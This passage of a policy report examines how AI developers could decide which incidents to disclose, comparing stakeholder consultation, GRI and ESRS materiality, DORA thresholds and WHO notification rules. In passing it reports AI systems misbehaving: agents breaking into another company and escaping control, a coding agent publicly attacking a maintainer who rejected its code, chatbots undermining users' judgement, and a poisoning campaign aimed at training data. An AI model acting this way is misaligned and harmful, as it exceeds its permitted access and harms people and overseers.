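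*Matter of opinion* (Puroila and Mäkelä, 2019) makes a more basic criticism. It analyses 44 sustainability reports from leading companies and argues that the companies presented their assessments as neutral measurement, although deciding what matters is a value judgement. It also argues that the matrix makes stakeholders appear to agree. In the example, a dot at 3.3 for the rejections would hide that the firms buying hiring software scored them 2 and the applicants scored them 5.

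Puroila and Mäkelä studied what companies published, so their evidence is more about how companies present decisions than how they make them. WBCSD's interviews suggest that the problem also affects how companies make decisions, since they were using weights that readers could not see.

*Rise and Fall of the Materiality Matrix* lists studies that praise the matrix for showing priorities at a glance. It also found that 52 of 60 companies had published one at least once between 2014 and 2020. When GRI proposed dropping the matrix, some respondents asked to keep it while others welcomed the change. GRI still lets companies publish a chart showing their ranked topics and the threshold they chose.

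An AI developer could keep most of the benefit by publishing a ranked list of incidents with each group's score beside it. Readers could then see where the groups disagree and recalculate the ranking with different weights, though the developer would still have to defend its threshold for disclosure. Some companies already add a table of scores by group to their materiality matrix.

### Who takes part in practice

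S&P Global assessed the sustainability practices of 6,793 companies in 2024. Van der Lugt, Andérez and MacFarland, who analysed the results for S&P, found that 4,551 publicly described how they decide what is material. Of these, 78% involved external stakeholders and 70% used a matrix or a similar method.

The 78% is equivalent to about 52% of all the companies S&P assessed. That figure does not measure how many companies spoke to people they had harmed, because "external stakeholders" can include investors and business customers.

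WBCSD's interviewees acknowledged that companies tend to consult people from their own networks, such as non-governmental organisations they already work with. These people know the company well, but they often rely on the same information as the company and so are less likely to notice a new risk. Some companies had tried contacting strangers, who replied less often. An AI developer that consulted only the researchers it pays to test its models would also be less likely to learn of new risks.

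There is some evidence about which groups companies overlook. In *Double Materiality in Practice*, Nahrstedt (2026) coded the sustainability reports of 241 large listed EU companies for the 2024 financial year. Allmendinger and colleagues based their remark about affected communities on this study. The table shows how many of the companies treated each group as a material topic under the ESRS.

| Topic | All 241 companies | 23 information technology companies |
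|---|---|---|
| Consumers and end-users | 70.5% | 65.2% |
| Workers in the value chain | 71.0% | Not given separately |
| Affected communities | 37.9% | 21.7% |

Almost every company (99.6%) also treated its own workforce as material.

Nahrstedt counted a topic as material if the company had identified any material harm, benefit, financial risk or financial opportunity, although Allmendinger and colleagues describe this as a finding about harms. The gap may also reflect real differences between industries. Nine of the 11 utilities treated communities as material, probably because people live near power plants and pipelines. So the figures don't prove that companies ignored communities they were harming.

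Only five of the 23 technology companies treated communities as material, which is a warning for AI developers. Software can harm people who live nowhere near the company and don't form a recognisable community, such as rejected job applicants, so a developer working through the ESRS topics could easily miss these people.

Some AI developers have begun to publish assessments of this kind. Zhipu AI (2026), a Chinese developer, says in its first ESG report that it assesses how much various matters affect stakeholders and prioritizes disclosing the more material topics. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, includes a sustainability report in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Zhipu AI's assessment ranks topics, as GRI's does, so it would need to be adapted to select individual incidents.

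### The case for consulting anyway

Consultation has these faults, but a developer that consulted nobody would probably miss more. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a comparison of recorded AI incidents with model cards, in which developers describe their models and the risks. It found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. Scam victims or a bank's fraud team would probably mention both. Other research they cite found that the people harmed are often not the system's users, so a developer that relies on user feedback will not hear from many of them.

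van der Lugt and colleagues point to research by the World Benchmarking Alliance on 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. It suggests that companies that engage with the people they affect perform better on human rights and decent work. This is only a correlation, and companies that already treat people well may simply be more willing to talk to them.

Consultation can also make the decision more legitimate. A developer has a conflict of interest when it decides which of its failures to reveal. If the people who were harmed can correct its account and argue for disclosure before it decides, outsiders have more reason to trust the decision. But a developer could hold meetings to lend credibility to a decision it has already made.

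GRI offers a partial safeguard by requiring a company to name the stakeholders and experts whose views informed its choice of topics. The company may also choose to report how their interests conflicted and how it resolved the conflicts. For an incident, a developer could go further and publish what the affected people asked for and why it refused any of their requests.

Some of the people affected may ask the developer not to disclose the incident. The parents of the child who received the overdose may want privacy, and the hospital may want to protect its reputation. GRI lets companies anonymise or aggregate information where stakeholders have a right to privacy. These requests could change how the developer describes the incident, but they don't make the overdose less severe.

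### Whom an AI developer can reach

GRI's guidance on consultation translates fairly directly to AI incidents:

- **Remove barriers.** GRI mentions language, cultural differences, imbalances of power and gender, and divisions within a community. A complaint form that requires an account would exclude someone who appears in a deepfake but has never used the product.
- **Start with the people worst affected.** The developer would contact the applicants its tool had wrongly rejected before it surveyed customers about hiring software in general.
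- **Protect people from reprisals.** Users may fear losing their accounts, contractors may fear losing work, and outside researchers may fear a lawsuit for breaking the terms of use. The developer could promise in writing not to punish anyone for reporting a problem in good faith.

GRI only recommends these steps, but because a company has to name the people it consulted, readers can at least notice who is missing.

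A developer can reach more people than its customer list suggests. The table gives some examples.

| Group | How to reach them | What they could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors | Internal reporting channels | Whether anyone gave an earlier warning, and which safeguards failed |
| Business customers | Account managers, or contracts that require them to report faults | How they used the output, how many people it affected, and how often their staff caught errors |
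| Individual users | Messages in the product, or complaints | What they did after reading an answer, and what it cost them |
| Outside researchers | A channel for reporting vulnerabilities | Whether they can reproduce the fault, and whether other models share it |
| Patients, job applicants and others harmed through a customer's product | The hospital, employer or other customer | How badly the incident hurt them, and whether they have recovered |
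| Organised third parties, such as news publishers | Direct contact, or their trade associations | When the harm began, and how much income they lost |

The hospital may refuse to pass on a message to the child's parents because of medical confidentiality or fear of a lawsuit. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may not know about all the risks arising across the organisations that provide and use their systems. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing with customers, before supplying a model, on how to contact people after an incident.

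The Turkish news outlets would have been much easier to consult, because they had published a joint appeal and could have shown Google their accounts. But the public claims about their lost traffic conflicted, so Google would have had to check them against its own records, and the outlets might reasonably have asked to see those records. A developer should test what people say about the severity of an incident as it would any other evidence.

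Time also limits consultation. In WBCSD's sample, 24% of companies updated their assessment every year, 23% did so less often, and the rest gave no timetable. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline leaves no time for a survey. A developer could ask groups in advance which kinds of harm worry them and how they would want to hear about an incident. After an incident, it could file any report the law requires, contact the people worst affected, and revise its severity score as they reply. If the parents write three weeks later that their child now needs dialysis, the developer should raise the score for irremediable character and reconsider any decision not to disclose.

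## When those affected cannot be consulted

The parents could tell the developer about their child's dialysis because they knew about the overdose and could find out where it came from. Many people affected by AI incidents are harder to consult. A developer cannot contact people who will start using its model next year, and a tenant whom a landlord turned down may never learn that software was involved in the decision.

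These people are a problem for any stakeholder-defined test, which is a rule under which the concerns that stakeholders express decide, wholly or partly, what a developer discloses. The argument against such a test has five steps:

1. Under a stakeholder-defined test, an incident counts for more when the people consulted express more concern about it.
2. People can express concern about an incident only if the developer can identify them, they know about the incident and how it affects them, and they have enough reason to speak.
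3. AI incidents can harm people who do not meet all of these conditions.
4. The test then ignores the harm to those people or gives it too little weight.
5. Meeting the conditions has little to do with how badly an incident hurts someone, so the test can miss grave harm as easily as slight harm.

The problem is serious because the test can miss people who suffer serious harm as well as those with trivial complaints. A family that loses its home through a software fault may know as little about the software as someone who sees a badly chosen advertisement.

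The third step is a factual claim, and it is hard to measure how often it holds because people who don't know that a system harmed them don't file complaints. Affected people may stay silent for four reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Why affected people stay silent

**Nobody can yet identify those affected.** Suppose a developer finds in November that its model sometimes doubles drug doses for small children, and a new hospital will install the model in March. The hospital's future patients have a strong interest in the fault, but nobody knows in November who they will be. The developer could instead consult parents whose children are in hospital now, since the future patients' parents will probably want much the same things. This stops working when customers put the model to new uses. If a school later uses it to advise pupils, nobody consulted in November will have had those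 pupils in mind.

Some people don't know that a system affected them. Suppose a tenant-screening tool confuses people who share a name, so landlords refuse some applicants because of a stranger's criminal record and give no reasons. The applicants could be reached, since the landlords have their phone numbers. But an applicant who doesn't know about the tool cannot complain about it, and a developer that counts complaints may conclude that the tool works well.

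The European Commission limits human rights reporting to "substantiated verified" incidents, and this limit could have the same weakness. If no applicant knows enough to complain, the wrongful refusals may stay unverified unless the company investigates them itself.

The developer could ask the landlords to tell the applicants what happened. It could then consult the applicants, but telling them would also be a disclosure, so the developer would have to make part of the disclosure decision before it consulted anyone.

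Consultation can miss a harm that is large in total but small for each person. Suppose a fault in a shopping assistant costs 20 million people 50 cents each, or $10 million in total. Hardly anyone would spend ten minutes on a survey about 50 cents. Even if the developer could question all 20 million, each might honestly rate their concern at 1 out of 5, and the average would be 1. More consultation would not help, because each person would describe only their own small loss.

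The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups whose members each have little at stake are harder to organise than small groups whose members have a lot at stake. Something similar happened in Turkey, where the news outlets protested because they were losing their income. Their readers lost a source of independent news, but each had much less reason to campaign. Companies rarely warned investors about harms of this kind either.

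Under a stakeholder-defined test, a developer decides whether to disclose an incident based on whether people are concerned about it, but outsiders can't be concerned about an incident until somebody tells them about it. This is true even of large customers the developer speaks to every week. If California's complaint against OpenAI is right, there were more than 50 losses of control that the public could not have expressed a view on.

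A developer could ask people in advance which kinds of incident would worry them. That works for familiar failures, but few people would have thought to mention hundreds of test agents breaking into another company. The developer could instead describe an incident in confidence to a few outsiders. They could judge the incident properly, but the developer would have chosen them, and they could not check its account with anyone else.

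### What a missing group does to the score

In the tenant-screening example, suppose the developer asks three groups to rate their concern about an incident from 1 to 5, and discloses incidents with an average rating of at least 3.5. Landlords answer 2, while the developer's employees and outside researchers both answer 3. The developer doesn't ask the refused applicants, who would answer 5 because some of them have nowhere to live. These figures are invented.

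| Groups counted | Calculation | Average | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three consulted groups | (2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 | 2.67 | No |
| The same groups and the refused applicants | (2 + 3 + 3 + 5) ÷ 4 | 3.25 | No |
| The same four groups, with 40% of the weight on the applicants | 0.6 × 2.67 + 0.4 × 5 | 3.6 | Yes |
| The three consulted groups, refused applicants, and their children as a separate group | (2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5) ÷ 5 | 3.6 | Yes |

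Finding the applicants and giving them an equal voice would not change the decision, although they are the only people the fault has harmed. To bring the average up to 3.5, they would have to score the incident at 6, and the scale stops at 5.

The applicants would need about 36% of the total weight to reach the threshold, but an equal share gives them only 25%. Counting their children as a separate group would also be enough, even though the fault would be no worse. With a threshold of 3, adding the applicants would have changed the decision. Looking for missing groups is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that a grave harm will count.

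The developer could instead disclose any incident that at least one group scores at 5. That rule would cover the wrongful refusals if the developer somehow obtained the applicants' score. It would also let landlords force the developer to disclose a minor billing error by giving it a 5.

### GRI's answer

GRI anticipated much of this problem. Under its guidance, a company should list the people it affects, including those who cannot articulate their views and those with whom it has no direct relationship, such as workers in a supply chain. Where it cannot reach people directly, it should consult experts. GRI also recognises that companies may be unable to consult widely when a harm is collective, as when corruption harms a whole population or greenhouse gas emissions harm people across borders.

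When a company cannot consult the people affected, it may consult "credible stakeholder representatives or proxy organizations", such as non-governmental organisations and trade unions. It may also do this when consulting individuals would damage a collective interest. For example, a company that plans to close a factory might consult the union, because approaching workers one by one could undermine their right to organise.

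This guidance covers future users, people who don't know they are affected, and widely spread harm. It is much less useful for incidents that outsiders have never heard of. Neighbours can often see that a factory is polluting a river, and a union can object to a closure once the company announces it, but a tenants' association cannot raise a matching error that only the developer has seen.

The guidance also lets the company judge which representatives are credible. A developer could consult a single friendly organisation, name it in the report, and claim to have followed the guidance. This risk is smaller under GRI's current rule, where representatives only provide evidence about the harm, than under a stakeholder-defined test, where their score would in effect be a vote on behalf of people who never chose them.

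### Nature as a silent stakeholder

The ESRS extend the idea to nature. Their 2023 general standard, published by EFRAG, let companies consider nature as "a silent stakeholder" and use ecological and species conservation data in their assessments.

EFRAG's *Comparative Table of Texts* (2025) shows the idea in both drafts of the revised standard, and the adopted version, EFRAG's *Revised ESRS 1* (2026), keeps it with the wording "silent affected stakeholder". The revision removed the sentence about ecological data, but this probably has little practical effect, because the new standard lists scientific data and expert advice among the usual sources for any materiality assessment.

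EFRAG's non-binding guidance for the 2023 standards explains how a company might represent a silent stakeholder. The company works out whom or what it is likely to affect, reviews research on the effects, consults organisations that can act as proxies, and checks its estimates with experts. It may use data on bird populations, water bodies or forests to represent nature.

A developer could follow the same steps for the refused applicants. It could search its logs for people who shared a name with someone with a criminal record, and look for research on what happens to families after a refusal. It could then ask a tenants' association and a housing researcher to check its estimate.

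Data of this kind would also reveal an incident before anyone complained. But independent scientists can usually count the birds near a company's factory, while only the developer and its customers can count the wrong matches. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's figures unless someone had the power to inspect its logs. For future users there is nothing to count yet, so the developer would have to rely on forecasts.

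People also have preferences that data may not show. Some applicants might want a public announcement so that other landlords stop using the tool. Others might prefer a private correction, because publicity could link their names with somebody else's crimes.

Under EFRAG's revised standard, companies need only use information that is available "without undue cost or effort" and need not search exhaustively. They may also use regional or sector averages instead of direct information from their value chain. An average error rate for tenant-screening tools, however, would not reveal a fault in one particular tool.

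### Choosing someone to speak for them

Civil society groups are the most common substitute for the people affected. But a tenants' association, for example, has no mandate from people who have never heard of it, and the developer decides whether to invite it. EFRAG's guidance accepts legitimate representatives, but also organisations that the company itself considers appropriate, which makes it easier to choose an agreeable one.

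Such groups can know things that no individual does. An association that hears from 300 refused applicants may notice that many have common surnames, while each applicant would blame bad luck. Groups can also speak for people who would be in danger if they spoke up, such as dissidents a government tracks with AI. But they tend to form around harms people already recognise, and they depend on donors and volunteers, so victims of a new kind of AI harm may have no group to represent them for years.

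European rule-makers have also disagreed about how much companies should consider these groups. An early draft in EFRAG's comparison states that civil society, non-governmental organisations and trade unions "are proxies" for affected stakeholders, but the adopted text states only that they "can be proxies".

In *ESRS challenges and improvement proposals* (2026), the European Round Table for Industry, a forum of leaders of large companies, wanted to narrow the definition of the people for whom companies write their reports to those who contribute to a company or whom it directly affects. It listed investors, employees, customers, suppliers and directly affected local communities. That list would exclude a tenants' association and, it seems, a refused applicant in a distant city. The definition in the adopted standard still includes civil society.

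A weakness of consulting experts is that the developer usually chooses and pays them. But they can read its logs, reproduce a fault and sign a confidentiality agreement, so an expert panel is one of the few practical ways to get an outside view of an undisclosed incident.

Da-Strategy, a Russian consultancy, objected in a public comment on the draft of GRI (2021) that experts are "people of the knowledge, not of the interest" and warned that companies could manipulate them. A statistician might calculate that the screening tool wrongly rejected 900 families, but would have no special insight into what those families wanted. Letting an outside body choose the panel would make manipulation harder. GRI's examples of independent experts include national human rights institutions, which companies do not appoint.

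A government can also create a permanent office for people who are not yet born. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 established a Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and makes recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to.

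A developer could not dismiss such a commissioner for giving unwelcome advice. But the Welsh duties apply to public bodies, so the commissioner has no comparable power over a private AI company. The office is also designed for planning across generations, while a developer's future users may start using its product as soon as next week. Governments can also weaken these offices. Hungary's first parliamentary commissioner for future generations took office in 2008, and in 2012 the country merged the post into a general ombudsman's office.

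An equivalent for AI incidents might work inside an agency that already receives confidential reports, such as Cal OES in California. An official there could read each report and argue for publication on behalf of anyone who didn't know about the incident. SB 53 creates no such role. The official would also learn only about incidents that developers had to report, and so might never hear about a single child's death from a doubled dose.

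### A reasonable affected person

US securities law judges materiality by considering what would matter to a hypothetical reasonable shareholder, which avoids the need to poll real ones. This test also works for secret incidents, because the hypothetical shareholder is assumed to know about them.

A similar test could work for people affected by AI. An incident would be material if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person in the position of someone it affected, or could affect, would consider it important in deciding how to protect themselves or seek a remedy. This wording is an illustration and is not supported by court decisions.

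Medical law has a similar test of materiality. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks of treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

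Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her doctor did not warn her of a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The doctor thought the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small. The court rejected the idea that doctors need only tell patients what doctors usually tell them. An AI developer might likewise have sound technical reasons for thinking a fault unimportant, even though a reasonable patient or tenant would want to know about it.

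The test gives sensible results in the easier examples. A parent would want to know that a hospital's software had doubled doses, even if the fault had not yet hurt a child. An applicant would want to know that a tool had misidentified them as a criminal. Few people would need to hear that a fault had briefly spoiled the layout of a chatbot's answers.

The reasonable-person test works less well for widely spread harm. A reasonable person who lost 50 cents might not care, so the test would produce the same result as the survey. To include such harm, a regulator would have to let the imaginary person consider the total harm, perhaps as a citizen deciding which laws to support. But a curious citizen might want to read about nearly everything, so the requirement of a "substantial likelihood" would have to exclude trivial incidents.

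Affected people also differ from one another more than investors do. Most investors want to make money, so the reasonable investor has a fairly clear purpose. GRI gives the example of damage to a sacred space, which can severely harm the cultural rights of the people who value it even if nobody is physically hurt. An image model might reproduce ceremonial designs that a community shows only to certain members, and the developer's staff might imagine a reasonable person who sees only attractive patterns. The second part of the *Montgomery* test suggests counting any special concern that the developer knows or should know about, but the developer would still have to talk to people to learn of such concerns.

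The developer would be the first to apply the reasonable-person test, and it has an interest in finding that a reasonable person wouldn't care about the incident. Shareholders can sue if they later discover an omission, but people who never learn that a system harmed them won't know to sue. A regulator with access to undisclosed incidents would therefore have to check the developer's decisions.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each substitute deals with the four causes of silence.

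| Substitute | Future users | People unaware of the system | Widely spread harm | Undisclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society groups | If they resemble current users | If a group already follows the problem | Yes | Only if the developer tells them |
| Expert panel | Can estimate the risk | Can estimate how many there are | Can estimate the total | Yes, in confidence |
| Public office | Yes | If its remit includes them | Yes | Only with access to company records |
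| Data | Only as a forecast | Yes, if somebody records what happened | Can measure some kinds | Yes, but the developer usually holds it |
| Reasonable affected person | Yes | Yes | Only if the total harm counts | Yes, if a regulator can check |

A developer could combine these methods. For the screening tool, the developer might use its logs to estimate the number of wrongful refusals and ask a tenants' association how a refusal affects a family. An outside panel could then apply the reasonable-person test to both kinds of evidence.

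### Letting severity decide

All these substitutes are meant to supply the missing concern. A stronger solution is to stop requiring concern, which removes the first step of the argument. The developer would decide what to disclose based on severity, and consultation would help it judge severity. GRI has worked this way since 2021. The revised ESRS are similar. In EFRAG's text, the results of talking to affected people are "a key input".

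Under this approach, the landlords' low concern no longer counts against the refused applicants. If the developer scores the loss of a home at 5 for scale, the incident keeps that score whether or not any applicant complains. How the developer divides people into groups doesn't affect the score either. For widely spread harm, the developer scores the total effect instead of averaging millions of small complaints.

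Being unable to consult the people affected can still distort the result, because the developer has less evidence. It may know that its tool wrongly rejected 900 families but not that 40 of them became homeless. It might then score the scale of the harm at 3, rather than the 5 it would have given after interviews, and the people it could not consult would again count for less.

One remedy is to record a range of plausible scores and use the highest until there is better evidence. If the range is 3 to 5, the developer would use 5. This would resolve doubts in favour of the people the rule protects, as in the TSC case. The developer would disclose some incidents that turned out to be minor, but it would also have a reason to investigate, since better evidence could lower the score. The range would have to rest on some evidence, because otherwise any fault could score 5.

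Relying on severity also has a drawback, because it gives the developer more control over the result. Aljaohra Altuwaijri, an academic in Saudi Arabia, told GRI that its new definition moved a fundamental part of reporting from stakeholders to organisations. The Forest Peoples Programme, a non-governmental organisation, argued that a company should not be the sole judge of its impacts. It wanted the people affected, or their freely chosen representatives, to say how grave a harm was. Future users cannot choose representatives, but the refused applicants could if somebody told them what had happened.

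The same organisation proposed requiring a company to explain why if it denied any connection with an impact that others widely recognised. This would suit AI incidents well, because a developer that rejected a tenants' association's account would have to publish its reasons, and other people could test them.

GRI already requires companies in industries with their own sector standard to list any topic in the standard that they decide is not material and explain why. A sector standard for AI could include errors in screening tools, for example. Experts and affected groups would then have raised the subject before any particular incident, and a developer would have to explain leaving it out.

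Another drawback is that concern alone is no longer enough to get an incident disclosed, even when a near miss alarms outside researchers. Groups that cannot influence the result may also stop taking part in consultations.

A developer could reduce this problem by using expressed concern only to add incidents to the disclosure list, never to remove them. It would first score severity and disclose every incident above a threshold, however little concern anyone had expressed. It would then add incidents below the threshold that had raised strong concern. The wrongful refusals would qualify because of their severity, and the near miss because of the researchers' concern. Well-organised groups would obtain some disclosures that mattered little to anyone else, but that is a smaller fault than leaving out a severe harm because its victims didn't know about it.

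Even a correct severity score doesn't guarantee disclosure. The Danish Institute for Human Rights asked GRI to state that companies should always prioritize severe human rights impacts in their reports, so that a company's own threshold could not exclude them. The final standard still lets each company set the threshold. A developer could therefore give the wrongful refusals a 5 and still not disclose them if it considered enough other incidents worse.

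## Setting the line for disclosure

In GRI's fourth step, a company ranks its topics and decides how many to report, starting from the top, so it can leave out even a severe harm. GRI sets no minimum score or number of topics: "Where to set the threshold is up to the organization."

GRI sets some limits on this freedom. It advises the company to write down its threshold, test it with experts and likely readers of the report, and have its board approve the final list. The company cannot leave out a topic just because it is hard to report on or not yet managed. An AI developer could not omit loss of control on the grounds that it had no policy for it. But it could still report five topics and leave out the sixth, however serious the sixth was.

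### Why ranking does not suit incidents

Because the ranking is relative, two developers can treat the same event differently. For example, a large developer and a small one might each leak the medical notes of 3,000 patients, and each disclose only its three worst incidents of the year. If the leak is among the three worst at only one of them, the other would not disclose it.

| Rank | Large developer | Small developer |
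|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminals use its model to shut down a city's water supply | **Leak of 3,000 patients' medical notes** |
| 2 | Two users die after following its chatbot's medical advice | Its customer service bot wrongly refuses 200 refunds |
| 3 | Fraudsters use its voice-cloning tool to empty 40,000 bank accounts | Its service goes down for two hours |
| | *Not disclosed below this line* | *Not disclosed below this line* |
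| 4 | **Leak of 3,000 patients' medical notes** | A fault garbles the layout of some answers |

The patients lose the same privacy in both cases, but only the small developer discloses the leak. It also discloses a two-hour outage, because that was its third most serious incident. The large developer would have disclosed its leak in a year with fewer serious incidents. Under a ranking, a developer whose systems do more serious harm can therefore leave out incidents that are more serious than some another developer discloses.

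Ranking incidents also requires a complete list of them. GRI has companies review their topics once each reporting period, when they can compare everything that happened. If the leak happens in February, the large developer cannot know whether it will rank third or fourth for the year, and the patients need to hear about it long before December. Even if "privacy" is a material topic all year, staff still have to decide whether to disclose this particular leak.

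Only the fourth step, the ranking, causes these problems. A developer can still identify and score incidents continuously, as GRI recommends, and replace the ranking with a threshold that does not depend on its other incidents.

### A test of fixed criteria on ten incidents

Fixed criteria can also miss important incidents. Gomez and colleagues found no earlier work that had checked criteria for AI incidents against real cases, so they did this themselves. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, such as public health and finance. They reduced these to eight, which an assessor works through in order:

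1. Did AI help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does existing law exempt this area, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
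5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The assessor then escalates the incident internationally, issues an alert (which means sharing information or offering help), or discards it. A developer deciding what to disclose has a different purpose, so the results are only a partial guide.

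| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | A state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code; mass sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian-linked network that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | The exposed Moltbook database; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
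| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the hacking campaign. They were less reliable for the deepfakes and the psychological harm. Neither had reached level 4 on the written scale, but Gomez and colleagues escalated both after grouping many small harms together, relying on their judgement that the total was worse than the scale suggested.

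The school shooting shows how the purpose of a test affects its result. Gomez and colleagues excluded the case because AI had not caused the shooting and was only a possible means of detecting the danger. Under GRI's standard, a company can contribute to a harm by failing to prevent it, so a disclosure test based on that standard might include the case.

Ten incidents are a small sample, and the researchers who wrote the criteria also applied them. They accept that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. They assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in would probably have met the criterion for immediate escalation, because OpenAI had lost control of the agents.

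### Four faults in existing rules

Gomez and colleagues used the test to identify four faults in current rules, including SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

Most rules require disclosure only after harm is confirmed. But a developer may see its model help somebody with a weapon and never learn what that person did next, while the people who see the harm may not know a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before any harm occurs when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result.

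Rules also tend to apply to incidents one at a time. A single deepfake made with Grok might score 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues put the total harm from millions of them at 4 or 5. If a developer assessed each image separately, none would reach the disclosure threshold.

A developer's staff cannot apply a legal phrase such as "serious harm to a person's health" until someone decides what evidence to look for in the logs. For breaches of fundamental rights, they would have to list every relevant duty in EU law, decide what counts as a breach of each, and find a sign of it in their data. Numerical thresholds avoid this difficulty but can be set much too high. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall well below SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe.

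The last fault concerns ongoing harms, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 showed a severe potential for "disempowerment", meaning roughly that the chatbot could undermine a user's judgement. That share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

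These figures do not show how many people the chatbots harmed. Some of ChatGPT's users would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have turned to it because they were. But Gomez and colleagues also mention reports of hospitalisations and deaths, so a disclosure rule should not ignore the problem. A rule written for single events handles it badly because the harm has no clear beginning or end. Either the harm counts as an incident and the developer has to report it every day, which soon makes the reports meaningless, or it doesn't count and harm on a very large scale may never appear in any report.

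Better thresholds alone would not correct these faults, because a developer cannot score a kind of harm that nobody has defined or apply a threshold to data that nobody collects. Developers also cannot see some incidents. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern.

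### Thresholds and grouping in financial law

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and also meets at least two of the following:

| Criterion | Main thresholds |
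|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would matter to the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a critical function |
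| Geography | An impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data | A loss of data, or damage to it, that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost to the firm | More than €100,000 |

A malicious break-in that could lead to a loss of data is enough without any other threshold.

Gomez and colleagues recommend DORA's thresholds as measurable and realistic, but their summary leaves out the rule that an incident must meet two of them. That rule excludes many small faults, and it could also exclude an AI incident that is grave in only one respect. For example, a child's overdose might affect one patient in one country, last a few minutes and cost the developer nothing.

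The client thresholds are more useful because they avoid the problem with GRI's ranking. The European Commission added the threshold of 100,000 clients mainly for larger firms, where an incident can affect many people without reaching 10% of clients. The fixed threshold is lower than the 10% threshold for any service with more than a million clients. For a chatbot with 500 million users, 10% would be 50 million people.

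Other thresholds would need replacing. DORA counts costs to the firm, including compensation it pays to customers, but not losses that customers bear. Media coverage and complaints also help an incident qualify, so an incident unknown to outsiders is less likely to be classified as major. An AI rule that copied these criteria would overlook some of the people consultation already misses.

DORA has a separate rule for repeated incidents. Several minor incidents count as one major incident if they:

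- happened at least twice within six months;
- have the same apparent root cause;
- would together meet the criteria for a major incident.

Firms must check every month for groups of related incidents, although the smallest firms are exempt. An AI developer could use this rule almost unchanged. If its dosing system doubled doses at five hospitals between January and May, the developer would judge the five incidents together.

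The developer would have to decide what counts as the same cause, and a narrow definition would let it avoid grouping incidents. It could, for example, treat the same arithmetic error in two versions of a model as two causes. Gomez and colleagues make this harder by including causes in a model's capabilities or the context of its use, as well as technical ones. A developer also sees only its own incidents. If the same weakness affects three companies' models, only someone who receives reports from all three can group the incidents.

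DORA is less helpful on near misses. It allows but does not require firms to report a "significant cyber threat" that has not yet led to an incident. A threat is significant only if it has a high probability of materialising, so a rare failure that could kill someone would not qualify. GRI, by contrast, gives severity priority over likelihood when human rights are at stake.

### Diseases that countries must always report

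The 2024 text of the International Health Regulations, by contrast, requires a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), or human influenza caused by a new subtype. Health officials do not first have to estimate how bad the outbreak might become. Gomez and colleagues modeled their criterion for immediate escalation on this list, though they do not mention polio. The amended regulations took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025).

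For other events that might concern more than one country, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The country must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions. An event can be serious even if it has caused few or no human cases, much as a near miss can have high potential severity.

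The questions are necessary because no list covers every danger. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have been on a list, but anyone would have called it unusual. Gomez and colleagues rejected novelty as a criterion because novelty alone does not justify escalation. WHO's method deals with that objection by requiring a second reason to escalate.

AI developers would find a list harder to apply than health officials do, because there is no standard test for "loss of control" as there is for smallpox. The list would have to describe something staff can observe, such as a model running commands on a computer it had no permission to use.

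### Reporting a change in the rate of harm

Neither a list nor a severity threshold works well for a harm that keeps occurring. Health services face the same problem with common diseases, so WHO's regulations require them to detect illness and death "above expected levels" for the time and place. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, under which the developer would monitor how often a harm occurs and report an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution.

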